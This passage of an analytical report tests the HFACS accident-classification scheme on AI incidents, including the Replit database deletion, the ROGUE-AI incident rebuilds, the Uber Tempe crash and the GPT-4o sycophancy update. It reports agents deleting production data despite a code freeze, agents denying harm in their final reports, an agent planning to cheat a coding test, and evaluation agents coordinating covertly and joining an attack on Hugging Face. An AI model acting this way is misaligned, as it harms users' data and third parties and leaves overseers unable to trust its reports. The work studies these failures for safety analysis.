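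Agents can also cause harm by coordinating well. HFACS does not anticipate this, and coding such an incident as poor crew coordination would misdescribe it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, some of which had impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers recreated the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 posted. In a version with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

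The category of physical or mental limitation fits in part, because a task can require more information than an agent has or more steps than it can take. According to SaaStr's account, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain its mistake about rollbacks. HFACS has no category for unclear or conflicting tasks. The nearest is crew resource management, which covers briefings, or supervision if the person who set the task counts as a supervisor. The physical environment matters for a car or a robot but had no role in this incident.

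Adverse physiological states and personal readiness have no counterpart in software, since an agent cannot be ill or short of sleep. Those categories could apply to Lemkin, after what SaaStr calls "100+ straight hours of vibe coding". Most of the adverse mental states don't fit an agent either, but its messages could lead a coder to use that category. In one, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model produced this explanation when Lemkin asked for one, and no independent evidence shows that any such state preceded the deletion. The U.S. Department of Defense's procedure makes this miscoding more likely, because it requires a precondition attached to the individual for every unsafe act. A coder who applied that rule to an agent would have few codes to choose from, and panic would be the obvious one.

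### What happens when researchers rebuild incidents

The system in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, called ROGUE-AI, makes it possible to test preconditions and acts separately. It uses AI agents to find reports of incidents, identify the cause that each report blames, and rebuild the incident offline with invented data. Each rebuild normally has a matched control, which is the same except that it lacks the blamed hazard. Ordinary code then checks whether harm occurred, for example whether records are missing. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

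τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

Because the researchers set the hazard themselves, a difference too large to be chance shows that the hazard causes harm in the rebuild.

The study collected 253 incidents and built 108 replications of 96 of them. Five current models from four vendors ran each replication three times with the hazard and three times without it. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. In 51 replications, none of the five models caused the harm. Using older models or repairing the replication later reproduced it in 39 of those, which brought the total to 89% of the 108 replications.

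In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a broken search during a code freeze. A project file states that testing and production share a database, and the test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix erases 1,206 records. The models did this in about half of the sessions. In all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived. This is good evidence that the shared database was a cause. It is weaker evidence about what the agent did in the original incident, because the researchers had to reconstruct how the deletion happened, and in their version the agent never chooses to delete anything.

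The results also varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, erased nothing in 60 further sessions, and two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, asked for permission first. The Replit case is therefore a partial exception to the general finding that the environment and task mattered far more than the model. That finding also depends on the sample. The researchers chose incidents to cover 38 kinds of failure and ran them on five recent models, so the rebuilds were bound to differ more than the models did. The finding therefore does not measure how much preconditions and acts contribute to incidents in general.

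A GPT model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found none in which the agent's text named the hazard before the harmful step. In 64 sessions, something the agent had already read showed the hazard, and in 15 the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. An HFACS coder could call the 64 sessions errors of attention or judgement. In the other 100, the agent had not seen the hazard, and the coder would have to find out whether it could have looked.

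The researchers then took 208 harmful sessions from all five models and cut each one off just before the harmful step. They had the same model choose that step again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one change at a time, such as a warning or a repeated rule. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. The researchers did not make the approximate translation into HFACS in the right-hand column.

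| Result of the reruns | Sessions | Nearest HFACS coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure in it, halved harm | 63 | Precondition or supervision |
| A warning about the hazard halved harm, whether it came early or late | 53 | Precondition: missing information |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message halved harm | 32 | Skill-based error: a lapse of memory |
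| Harm persisted under every change, including a warning just before the step | 42 | Decision error, or violation if a rule forbade the step |
| The model rarely repeated the harmful step | 14 | Skill-based error: a slip |

A session can appear in more than one row, and some sessions fit none. Of the 118 sessions in which at least one change removed the harm, 94 involved the task's request or a hazard the agent had not seen. Coders should therefore look for preconditions first, and code the act itself only when the log shows what information the agent had at the time. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the harmful step despite every warning in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of its 49, so a coder who recorded only preconditions would miss this difference between the models.

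### The model as operator or as equipment

The coding also depends on whether the analyst treats the agent as the operator or as equipment. Lemkin treated it as equipment when he called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool". The table shows the same facts coded both ways.

| Fact | Agent as operator | Agent as equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes the records | Unsafe act | Equipment failure, which HFACS does not classify |
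| One database serves testing and production | Precondition | Precondition |
| Lemkin keeps building after seeing fake data and unrequested changes | Unsafe supervision, possibly failure to correct a known problem | Unsafe act, probably a decision error |
| The agent's design and reliability | Part of the operator | Precondition: technological environment |

Treating the agent as equipment keeps attention on the people who chose, built and configured it, and it needs no theory about the model. It also matches the military code for automated systems. But it can leave an incident without an unsafe act. In 62 of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI collection that harmed people outside a test, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. If the user only made a reasonable request, there is no human error at the lowest level, and the analysis reduces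 the sequence of choices that led to the harm to one entry for faulty equipment.

Treating the agent as the operator preserves that sequence. It also makes the user a supervisor, which overstates the control that many users have. Lemkin, for example, could not enforce the orders he gave.

Whether to classify an agent as an operator or as equipment can reasonably depend on how much it decides for itself. If a person approves each step, the person is the operator and the agent is equipment. If the agent chooses and carries out the steps, as Replit's did, it is closer to an operator, even if its user wanted to approve them. Many incidents will need codes for both a person and an agent, so each code should record which one it describes. Otherwise, a rise in "decision errors" across a database could mean that agents got worse, users got careless, or coders changed how they classified agents.

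### Using the categories to describe behaviour

An analyst can treat the agent as the operator without believing that it has a mind like a pilot's. Ezell and colleagues use their own cognitive categories this way. In one of their examples, some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when it is written in base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits. Classifying this as a failure of understanding groups it with other cases in which models treat the same content differently when its form changes, for example in another language, and this helps testers decide what to test next.

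HFACS categories can serve the same purpose if coders define them by tests. A slip is a harmful step that the same model rarely repeats in the same situation. A memory lapse is a harmful step that becomes much less frequent when someone repeats the rule to the model.

One objection to applying HFACS's categories to models is that it keeps their names but loses their meaning. Shappell and Wiegmann wanted categories that help identify remedies. A pilot who makes skill-based errors needs practice or fewer distractions, and one who is short of sleep needs rest. None of these remedies helps a model. Even reminders, which suit a forgetful person, did little in the ROGUE-AI tests. On the replications that each model had failed most often, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated the rule. A note stating both the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40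 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but harm still occurred in up to 62% of sessions for other models.

Supporters of the categories can reply that many aviation remedies change the situation, not the person, and that these do carry over. Separate databases, confirmation before a destructive step and warnings at the point of action would help a human engineer as well. In the replications where a simulated user had to confirm actions, the five models caused no harm. The reply is right, but it applies more to HFACS's preconditions than to its unsafe acts. For unsafe acts, the objection still holds against borrowing aviation's remedies, though not against using the labels to sort behaviour. Developers will have to measure which remedy works for which kind of failure, and will probably have to repeat this for each new model.

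### One model in many places

When HFACS analysts count accidents, they can treat each crew as a more or less separate case. A popular AI model may be running in thousands of places at once, but every copy has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so the same weaknesses. A hundred similar incidents might therefore reflect one fault and a large number of users, and a count of error types would depend on how widely the model is used as well as how safe it is.

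The repeated ROGUE-AI sessions support this worry. The researchers ran 15 replications of named incidents at least 30 times each on GPT-5.6-luna. The model caused harm in every session of four replications and in no session of five, including the Replit replication. The outcome varied in the other six. The sessions ran one at a time in a laboratory, so they measure how consistently one model fails, not how copies behave together in use. Errors can also recur across vendors, since all five models failed some of the same replications.

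Human errors are also correlated, because pilots share training schools, manuals and cockpit designs, and a bad procedure can mislead every pilot in a fleet. Copies of a model share the same weights, which is an extreme case of this problem, but investigators can reproduce a fault once and then test a fix for every copy. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed.

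Analysts can adjust for most of this by counting distinct faults, each defined by a model version and a hazard, separately from incidents. They should also expect the mix of errors to change quickly, because a vendor can replace a model overnight. In US commercial aviation, the mix hardly changed over 13 years. Counting faults this way does not help when one copy of a model checks another's work, because both may miss the same hazard. This matters for any safety case that relies on layers of defence.

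### Error, violation and written reasoning

Telling an error from a violation requires evidence of intention. For an agent, the two obvious sources are the reasoning it writes before it acts and the account it gives afterwards.

An agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence of its cause. In the Replit case, Lemkin's agent claimed to have destroyed months of work and was wrong about the rollback, so its admission that it "violated explicit instructions" deserves no special trust. In the ROGUE-AI tests, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers disregarded the agents' explanations when they looked for causes. The evidence also doesn't establish the "cover-up" reported in headlines about the Replit case, because a model can produce the same message by inventing a plausible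 answer or by hiding the truth.

Reasoning written before the act is better evidence, because it may contain the plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning described how it would cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests. But they also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces a model's answer. Models penalised in training for reasoning about cheating could also learn to hide the misbehaviour. A coder who finds a plan to break a rule therefore has fairly good evidence of a violation, but the absence of such a plan shows little. The same caution applies to the 164 sessions in which no agent named the hazard, because a model may use information that it does not mention.

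Investigators also have to infer human intentions from the circumstances, because pilots die, forget or protect themselves when questioned. With an agent, investigators can at least check whether the rule it broke was in the model's input, and rerun the step with the rule repeated, removed or reworded. If repeating the rule stops the behaviour, "lapse" is the better description. If the model breaks the rule however clearly the user states it, "violation" becomes more reasonable, although the model may be giving the rule too little weight, which is closer to a decision error.

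These tests need the original model, its settings and the full log, none of which is public for the Replit deletion. The available evidence supports two codes, one for the agent's departure from an explicit instruction and one for the shared database that let the departure reach live data. A neutral label such as "departure from instruction" would record the first without a claim about intent, whereas coding it as a violation would mean accepting the agent's confession as evidence of intent.

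## What does HFACS show when an automated-driving death is coded level by level?

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is much better documented than the Replit deletion, which left no public log and had no independent investigation. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing on public roads struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an avenue. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, studied the car's data, video from the cabin and Uber's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives evidence at all four levels of HFACS and on the government oversight above them.

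### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
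| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so a collision is imminent |

The changing labels mattered because of how Uber had designed the prediction step. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, not across it. It also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian and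 tracked their movement.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so going from no braking to the maximum would take 1.4 seconds. Preventing the crash would have required more braking than these limits allowed.

The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in. The software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had reserved emergency braking for crashes the car could still avoid completely. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

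The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

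### The operator, the company and the state

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

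Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience managing it.

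Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated vehicles. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash required companies testing without a person in the car to send the state a written statement, but Uber had a person in the car and so sent nothing.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against over-reliance on automation contributed, and the NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The statement of cause does not mention the software's misclassification. The NTSB regarded errors as normal in a system under development and held Uber responsible for managing them.

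### First coding: the test operator in the pilot's place

If the safety driver is coded as the operator, the unsafe act is watching a show while responsible for the car. This is a violation rather than an error, because Uber banned phone use and streaming records show that she used hers. The evidence is much stronger than in the case of Replit's agent because it does not depend on her own account.

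The violation is harder to classify as routine or exceptional, because that depends on whether Uber tolerated phone use. Uber retrained or dismissed everyone it caught, but it seldom checked. The safest choice is to code it only as "violation".

One of several preconditions is an adverse mental state. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. But in the same report, the NTSB described an earlier 26.5-second look down as deliberate. Complacency may explain why she felt safe watching a show, but doing so was still a knowing breach of the rules, not a lapse of attention.

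The NTSB also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which supports a code for physical or mental limitation. The case for coding darkness under physical environment is weaker, because the road had streetlights and, in a test a few days later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment in the operator, so its findings don't support codes for an adverse physiological state or poor personal readiness.

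Every flaw in the software, from its unstable labels to its delayed braking, goes into the remaining precondition, technological environment.

At the supervisory level, the failure to review the video counts as inadequate supervision. Sending one person out to do two jobs is a planned inappropriate operation, although it could also be coded as resource management, because Uber changed its staffing to run more cars. "Failure to correct a known problem" is poorly supported. Uber knew that some operators used phones, but there is no evidence that a supervisor knew this operator did.

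All three organisational categories apply. The lack of a safety division falls under resource management, the poor risk assessment under operational process, and the NTSB's criticism of the safety culture under organisational climate.

### Second coding: the software in the pilot's place

The software steered, braked and accelerated, while the human was there to intervene. If the operator is whoever chooses and carries out the steps, the software was the operator.

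Decision error fits the software's unsafe act better than perceptual error does, because the software carried out its plan as intended and the plan was wrong. The car's logs recorded no sensor failure, and the radar detected Herzberg before even an attentive driver was likely to notice her. The software then misjudged what she was and where she was going.

Unlike a pilot's decision error, the software's one-second delay before responding followed a rule that Uber's engineers had written long before. That rule accounts for both the active failure and the latent condition, so coding the delay only as the software's unsafe act would leave out the engineers who chose it.

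The table shows how the codes change. Some choices are debatable, especially where a human limitation needs a software equivalent in the second coding.

| Cause | Human as operator | Software as operator | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test operator watches a show | Unsafe act: violation | Supervision: supervisory violation | Moves up |
| Test operator becomes complacent | Precondition: adverse mental state | No category for a supervisor's state of mind | Drops out |
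| Software predicts the wrong path | Precondition: technological environment | Unsafe act: decision error | Moves down |
| Design discards tracking records and gives pedestrians no goal of crossing mid-block | Precondition: technological environment | Precondition: physical or mental limitation | Same level, new category |
| Software delays braking and does not brake to soften an impact | Precondition: technological environment | Unsafe act: decision error; the rule itself is organisational (operational process) | Splits |
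| Software gives no alert when the delay begins | Precondition: technological environment | Precondition: crew resource management | Same level, new category |
| Volvo's safety systems are switched off | Precondition: technological environment | Precondition: technological environment | Stays |
| One test operator instead of two | Supervision: planned inappropriate operation, or organisational: resource management | Organisational: resource management | Moves up or stays |
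| Managers rarely review video | Supervision: inadequate supervision | Organisational: operational process | Moves up |
| No safety division, poor risk assessment | Organisational: resource management and operational process | The same | Stays |
| Inadequate safety culture | Organisational: climate | The same | Stays |
| Weak state and federal oversight | No category | No category | Stays outside |

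The organisational causes keep their codes because Uber employed the operator and also built the software. Across many crashes, a count of poor risk assessments would therefore depend little on who the coder considered the operator, while a count of unsafe acts would depend on it almost completely. The organisational total could also rise under the second coding, because failures by the operator's managers move up a level. Analysts therefore cannot compare totals from databases whose coders identified the operator differently.

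The second coding also misleadingly classifies the test operator as a supervisor. She had no say in the software, the staffing or the route, and her only power was to take the wheel.

### Many engineering causes, one category

In the first coding, five of the twelve causes get the same code, technological environment. A database that recorded only the code would show that something about the equipment had contributed to the crash, but not whether the fault lay in classification, prediction, braking or warnings, or whether someone had switched off a working safeguard.

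These differences matter because each cause had a different remedy. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 after changing its software. The new version kept an object's track when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and braked without the delay even if it could only soften an impact. Uber also changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands take priority, so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with a later version of the software, the car classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

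Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. An analyst who started with the first coding would easily arrive at these measures, because they directly address a violation and inadequate supervision. The code for technological environment would not lead the same analyst to the rule that discarded tracking records.

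The military version's single code for automated systems would not separate these causes either. A more useful version would have separate codes for detection, classification, prediction, choice of response, warnings to the human, and removed safeguards. Analysts could still combine these under "technological environment" to compare the crash with older ones.

A list like this would also help fill another gap in the evidence, because the NTSB does not set out which parts of Uber's software had learned their behaviour from data and which followed rules that engineers wrote. The unstable classification may well have come from a learned component, but the NTSB does not explain why the labels kept changing. The discarded tracks, the braking limits and the one-second delay were design choices. The crash is therefore a better test of whether HFACS can handle badly designed software than of whether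 it can handle learned behaviour. To test HFACS on learned behaviour, investigators would need to know, for example, how many people pushing bicycles at night the training data contained, and how often the classifier misclassified them.

### Eight methods applied to the same crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared HFACS with seven other methods by applying each one to the Tempe crash. They wanted to recommend a method for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions.

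| Method | How it works | Result for the Tempe crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AcciMap | Maps decisions and events at each level of society, with arrows between them | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards down to the phone |
| HFACS | Sorts causes into four levels | 12 failures, only one of them organisational |
| STAMP-CAST | Looks for inadequate control and feedback at each level | Failures at every level, mainly of control |
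| Fault tree analysis | Works backwards from the crash through the events that combined to cause it | The pedestrian's crossing, the disabled automatic braking and the late human response all had to coincide |
| Bow-tie | Shows threats and barriers on one side of a hazard, and recovery measures and consequences on the other | Six threats, and no barrier that worked |
| STEP | Plots each participant's actions on a timeline | The order of events, without management causes |
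| FRAM | Studies how variations in linked functions combine | 7 of 13 functions did not perform as safe operation required |
| EAST | Maps networks of tasks, information and people | Weak points in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information and 5 of 19 participants |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which covers every level from equipment to government. It did best on the theoretical and practical criteria and tied with fault tree analysis on the methodological criteria. HFACS has only four levels, so it normally leaves out regulators and government, though some later versions add them.

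The ratings depend on the researchers' own judgement. Some of the criteria also favour AcciMap because they come from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who created the method, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its good score on those criteria is no surprise. AcciMap has no built-in list of categories, so two analysts may describe the same cause in different words, which makes it hard to add up causes across incidents in an AI incident database. The fixed categories in HFACS let analysts count causes, but they lose some detail and coverage.

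Stanton and colleagues' HFACS coding differs from the first coding above in several places. They coded the operator's lost awareness of the road as a perceptual error, but by Shappell and Wiegmann's definitions it is an adverse mental state, since nothing misled her senses. They called the phone use a routine violation. They also coded Herzberg's crossing as a decision error and her intoxication as a precondition. But HFACS links an unsafe act to the supervisors and organisation behind it, and Herzberg, a member of the public rather than an Uber employee, had neither. Like the first coding, theirs put both the disabled Volvo systems and the software's misclassification under technological environment.

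Part of the difference comes from the evidence. Stanton and colleagues worked before the NTSB's final report and relied on a short preliminary report and news coverage. Their only organisational entry is a failure to identify risky behaviour in the testing programme. The final report added the missing safety division and plan, the rarely reviewed video and the weak safety culture, which together provide evidence for all three organisational categories. It also corrected some lower-level facts. Their analysis describes an unlit road, for example, but the NTSB found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for an attentive driver to see her.

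### Oversight beyond the company

Neither coding can include Arizona's part in the crash, because HFACS stops at the organisation that employs the operator. An analyst could add a fifth level for government. Here it would include both the state and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards. At the time of the NTSB's report, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

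The NTSB can make recommendations but cannot regulate. It asked NHTSA to require the self-assessments and evaluate them, and asked Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would deal with inattentive operators. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. The order gives investigators more records after a crash, but it does not require the review before testing that the NTSB had wanted.

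### What the crash cannot show about language models and agents

Uber's software performed one task on routes the company had mapped in advance, and it could only steer, brake and accelerate. An AI agent can receive almost any task in ordinary language and may have tools that let it send messages, spend money or delete files. Coding the Tempe crash therefore doesn't test several categories needed for classifying agent incidents, such as vague instructions, excessive permissions and attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

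The crash is also no help in separating a model's errors from its violations. Uber's software did what its engineers designed it to do, even when the design was bad. It had no instruction it could understand and then disregard, as Replit's agent may have done with the code freeze.

The second coding was possible only because the software worked in stages and recorded the result of each one. Investigators could see that it had detected Herzberg, labelled her wrongly and then predicted the wrong path. A language model has no equivalent log, and its written reasoning is not a reliable substitute. For most agent incidents, a coder would therefore have to infer a timeline like the one in the first table from the agent's outputs or by rerunning the model.

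## Do the supervision and organisation levels fit companies that build and deploy AI?

In the Tempe crash, every supervisory and organisational code applied to one company, Uber. Many AI products, however, involve a separate developer, deployer and tool suppliers, as well as a customer who gives the instructions. In HFACS, the operator has a supervisor, and both work for the same organisation. An analyst therefore has to decide who counts as the operator, the supervisor and the organisation before coding anything above the preconditions level.

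### Who supervises a model?

A squadron supervisor trains pilots, assigns flights, watches their performance and can ground someone who isn't fit to fly. With an AI model, these powers usually belong to different people. The user who approves an agent's actions can refuse a step but had no part in training the model. The deploying firm chooses the model's tasks and access. The developer's monitoring staff can see the same failure across many customers, and usually only the developer can retrain or withdraw the model. Automated monitors can check every output or action and block some of them, but they only apply rules that people gave them.

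The table tests the four HFACS categories of unsafe supervision against these candidates, using Shappell and Wiegmann's definitions.

| Category | User approving actions | Deploying firm | Developer's monitoring staff | Automated monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate supervision | Fits if the user had the time and information to check | Fits: vague instructions, nobody reading the logs | Fits: no test for a foreseeable failure, or slow detection | Fits poorly: a missed detection is a fault in equipment |
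| Planned inappropriate operation | Fits loosely: giving the agent a task beyond its ability | Fits best: wrong model for the job, or too much access | Fits only if the staff also decide on releases | Does not fit, because a monitor assigns no work |
| Failure to correct a known problem | Fits if the user could change the setup | Fits: leaving excessive access in place after a near miss | Fits best: leaving a known fault in a model that many firms use | Does not fit, though an ignored alarm is evidence against whoever received it |
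| Supervisory violation | Fits only if a rule binds the user, as it may bind an employee | Fits: bypassing the firm's own approval rules | Fits: skipping a required test | Does not fit, because a monitor cannot wilfully disregard a rule |

The deploying firm is the closest match to the HFACS supervisor because it assigns the work. The automated monitor is the least like a supervisor. Its failures belong under technological environment, with a second code for whoever chose the monitor or ignored its alarms.

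Coders may be most tempted to treat the user as the supervisor, but the user is also the easiest to blame unfairly. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) list four conditions that determine whether a person can step in before an AI error causes an accident: the delay between the output and its effect, how much of the system the person can see, how often and how closely they look, and whether they can correct the problem once they find it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds, so even a diligent user would not have had time to step in. Where the delay is short and visibility or attention is poor, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring protocol. Coders can also use the four conditions to decide who was responsible for supervision. If any of them kept the user from stepping in, the code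 for inadequate supervision belongs to whoever designed the approval step.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe what happens without such a test. A medical chatbot recommends a medicine that could harm the patient, and the hospital blames the nurse whose job now includes catching the chatbot's mistakes. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for the failures of a system they barely controlled, and they apply it to the test driver in Tempe. The term fits her less well than the nurse, because the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. It is a good warning against coding only the driver, but the code for her own actions still applies.

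Developers' monitoring can also fail. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack four days earlier. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

Several parties can supervise the same agent, so supervision codes, like codes for unsafe acts, should record whose failure they describe.

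### The GPT-4o update, step by step

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is a good test of the supervision and organisation levels because OpenAI described its own training, testing and release decisions. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's short post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives much more detail. The programmer Willison (2025), who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

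Neither account identifies anyone the update hurt. They list distress, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as possible effects of sycophancy. Under the OECD's definitions, a coder working from these accounts alone would record a hazard rather than an incident.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial but that together they had weakened the primary reward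 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the scores 1.5 points towards the flattering answer. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by half a point, but with both, the flattering answer wins by one point. Testing each change separately would therefore miss the problem.

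If the model takes the pilot's place, poor training would count as inadequate supervision. However, the people who chose the reward signals were designing a process for a whole product, so operational process, a category at the organisation level, fits at least as well. HFACS also treats a badly trained pilot as one who received too little training or guidance, whereas GPT-4o received plenty of training but learned the wrong thing.

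Before a release, OpenAI ran the model on test datasets, had experts try it by hand, ran safety evaluations and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The datasets and the A/B test gave good results. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and no release test tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but its research on related problems such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

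The missing test is an operational process failure, since that category covers risk monitoring. "Failure to correct a known problem" is harder to support because, although OpenAI knew about the general risk, nothing in its accounts shows that anyone had identified sycophancy in this version before launch.

**The release decision.** Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good metrics, and OpenAI decided to release it despite the testers' impressions. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

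The nearest HFACS code is planned inappropriate operation, because someone with authority released a model that wasn't fit for the job. The match is awkward, since HFACS has a category for honest misjudgement by pilots but not by managers. Supervisory violation doesn't apply, because problems with personality and tone did not formally block a launch at the time. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems, so an identical decision today could count as a violation. The number of supervisory violations therefore depends partly on how many rules a company has set for itself, and a company with no rules about releases would have no violations to count.

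OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HFACS classifies causes, so it has no code for a successful response. The speed of the rollout could be coded under operational process, because the update reached everyone before the company had watched it in wide use. The U.S. Department of Defense's procedure covers such conditions, which make the damage worse without causing the error.

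OpenAI also said that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle. Users therefore had less reason to suspect that the model had changed, and those who relied on it for personal advice were poorly placed to supervise it.

| Step | Best-supported code | Main alternative | Evidence that would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combining the training changes | Operational process | Inadequate supervision | Who set the reward weights, and who reviewed them |
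| No test for sycophancy | Operational process | Failure to correct a known problem | Whether anyone had asked for such a test and been refused |
| Release despite testers' doubts | Planned inappropriate operation | Operational process | Who made the decision, and under what deadline |
| Full rollout in two days | Operational process | None | Why the company did not expand access more slowly |

The last column shows why supervision and organisation are hard to separate here. HFACS distinguishes a line supervisor's decision from a senior executive's, but OpenAI writes "we" throughout its accounts, so a coder can't tell which of them approved the release. The accounts also contain nothing on staffing, budgets or competitors, which leaves no basis for coding resource management and little for organisational climate.

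Sorting these causes into separate layers also obscures a weakness they shared. User approval was one of the signals used in training, what the A/B test measured, and the reason OpenAI gave for releasing the update. Three layers of defence thus depended on whether users liked the answers, and people often like agreeable answers. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, and this case supports them because the failures had a common cause. Their criticism applies less to Shappell and Wiegmann's version, in which weaknesses at a higher level help to create those below. But even that version has no category for one weakness shared by several layers, whereas an analysis of control and feedback would start with that shared weakness.

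### When the causes belong to several companies

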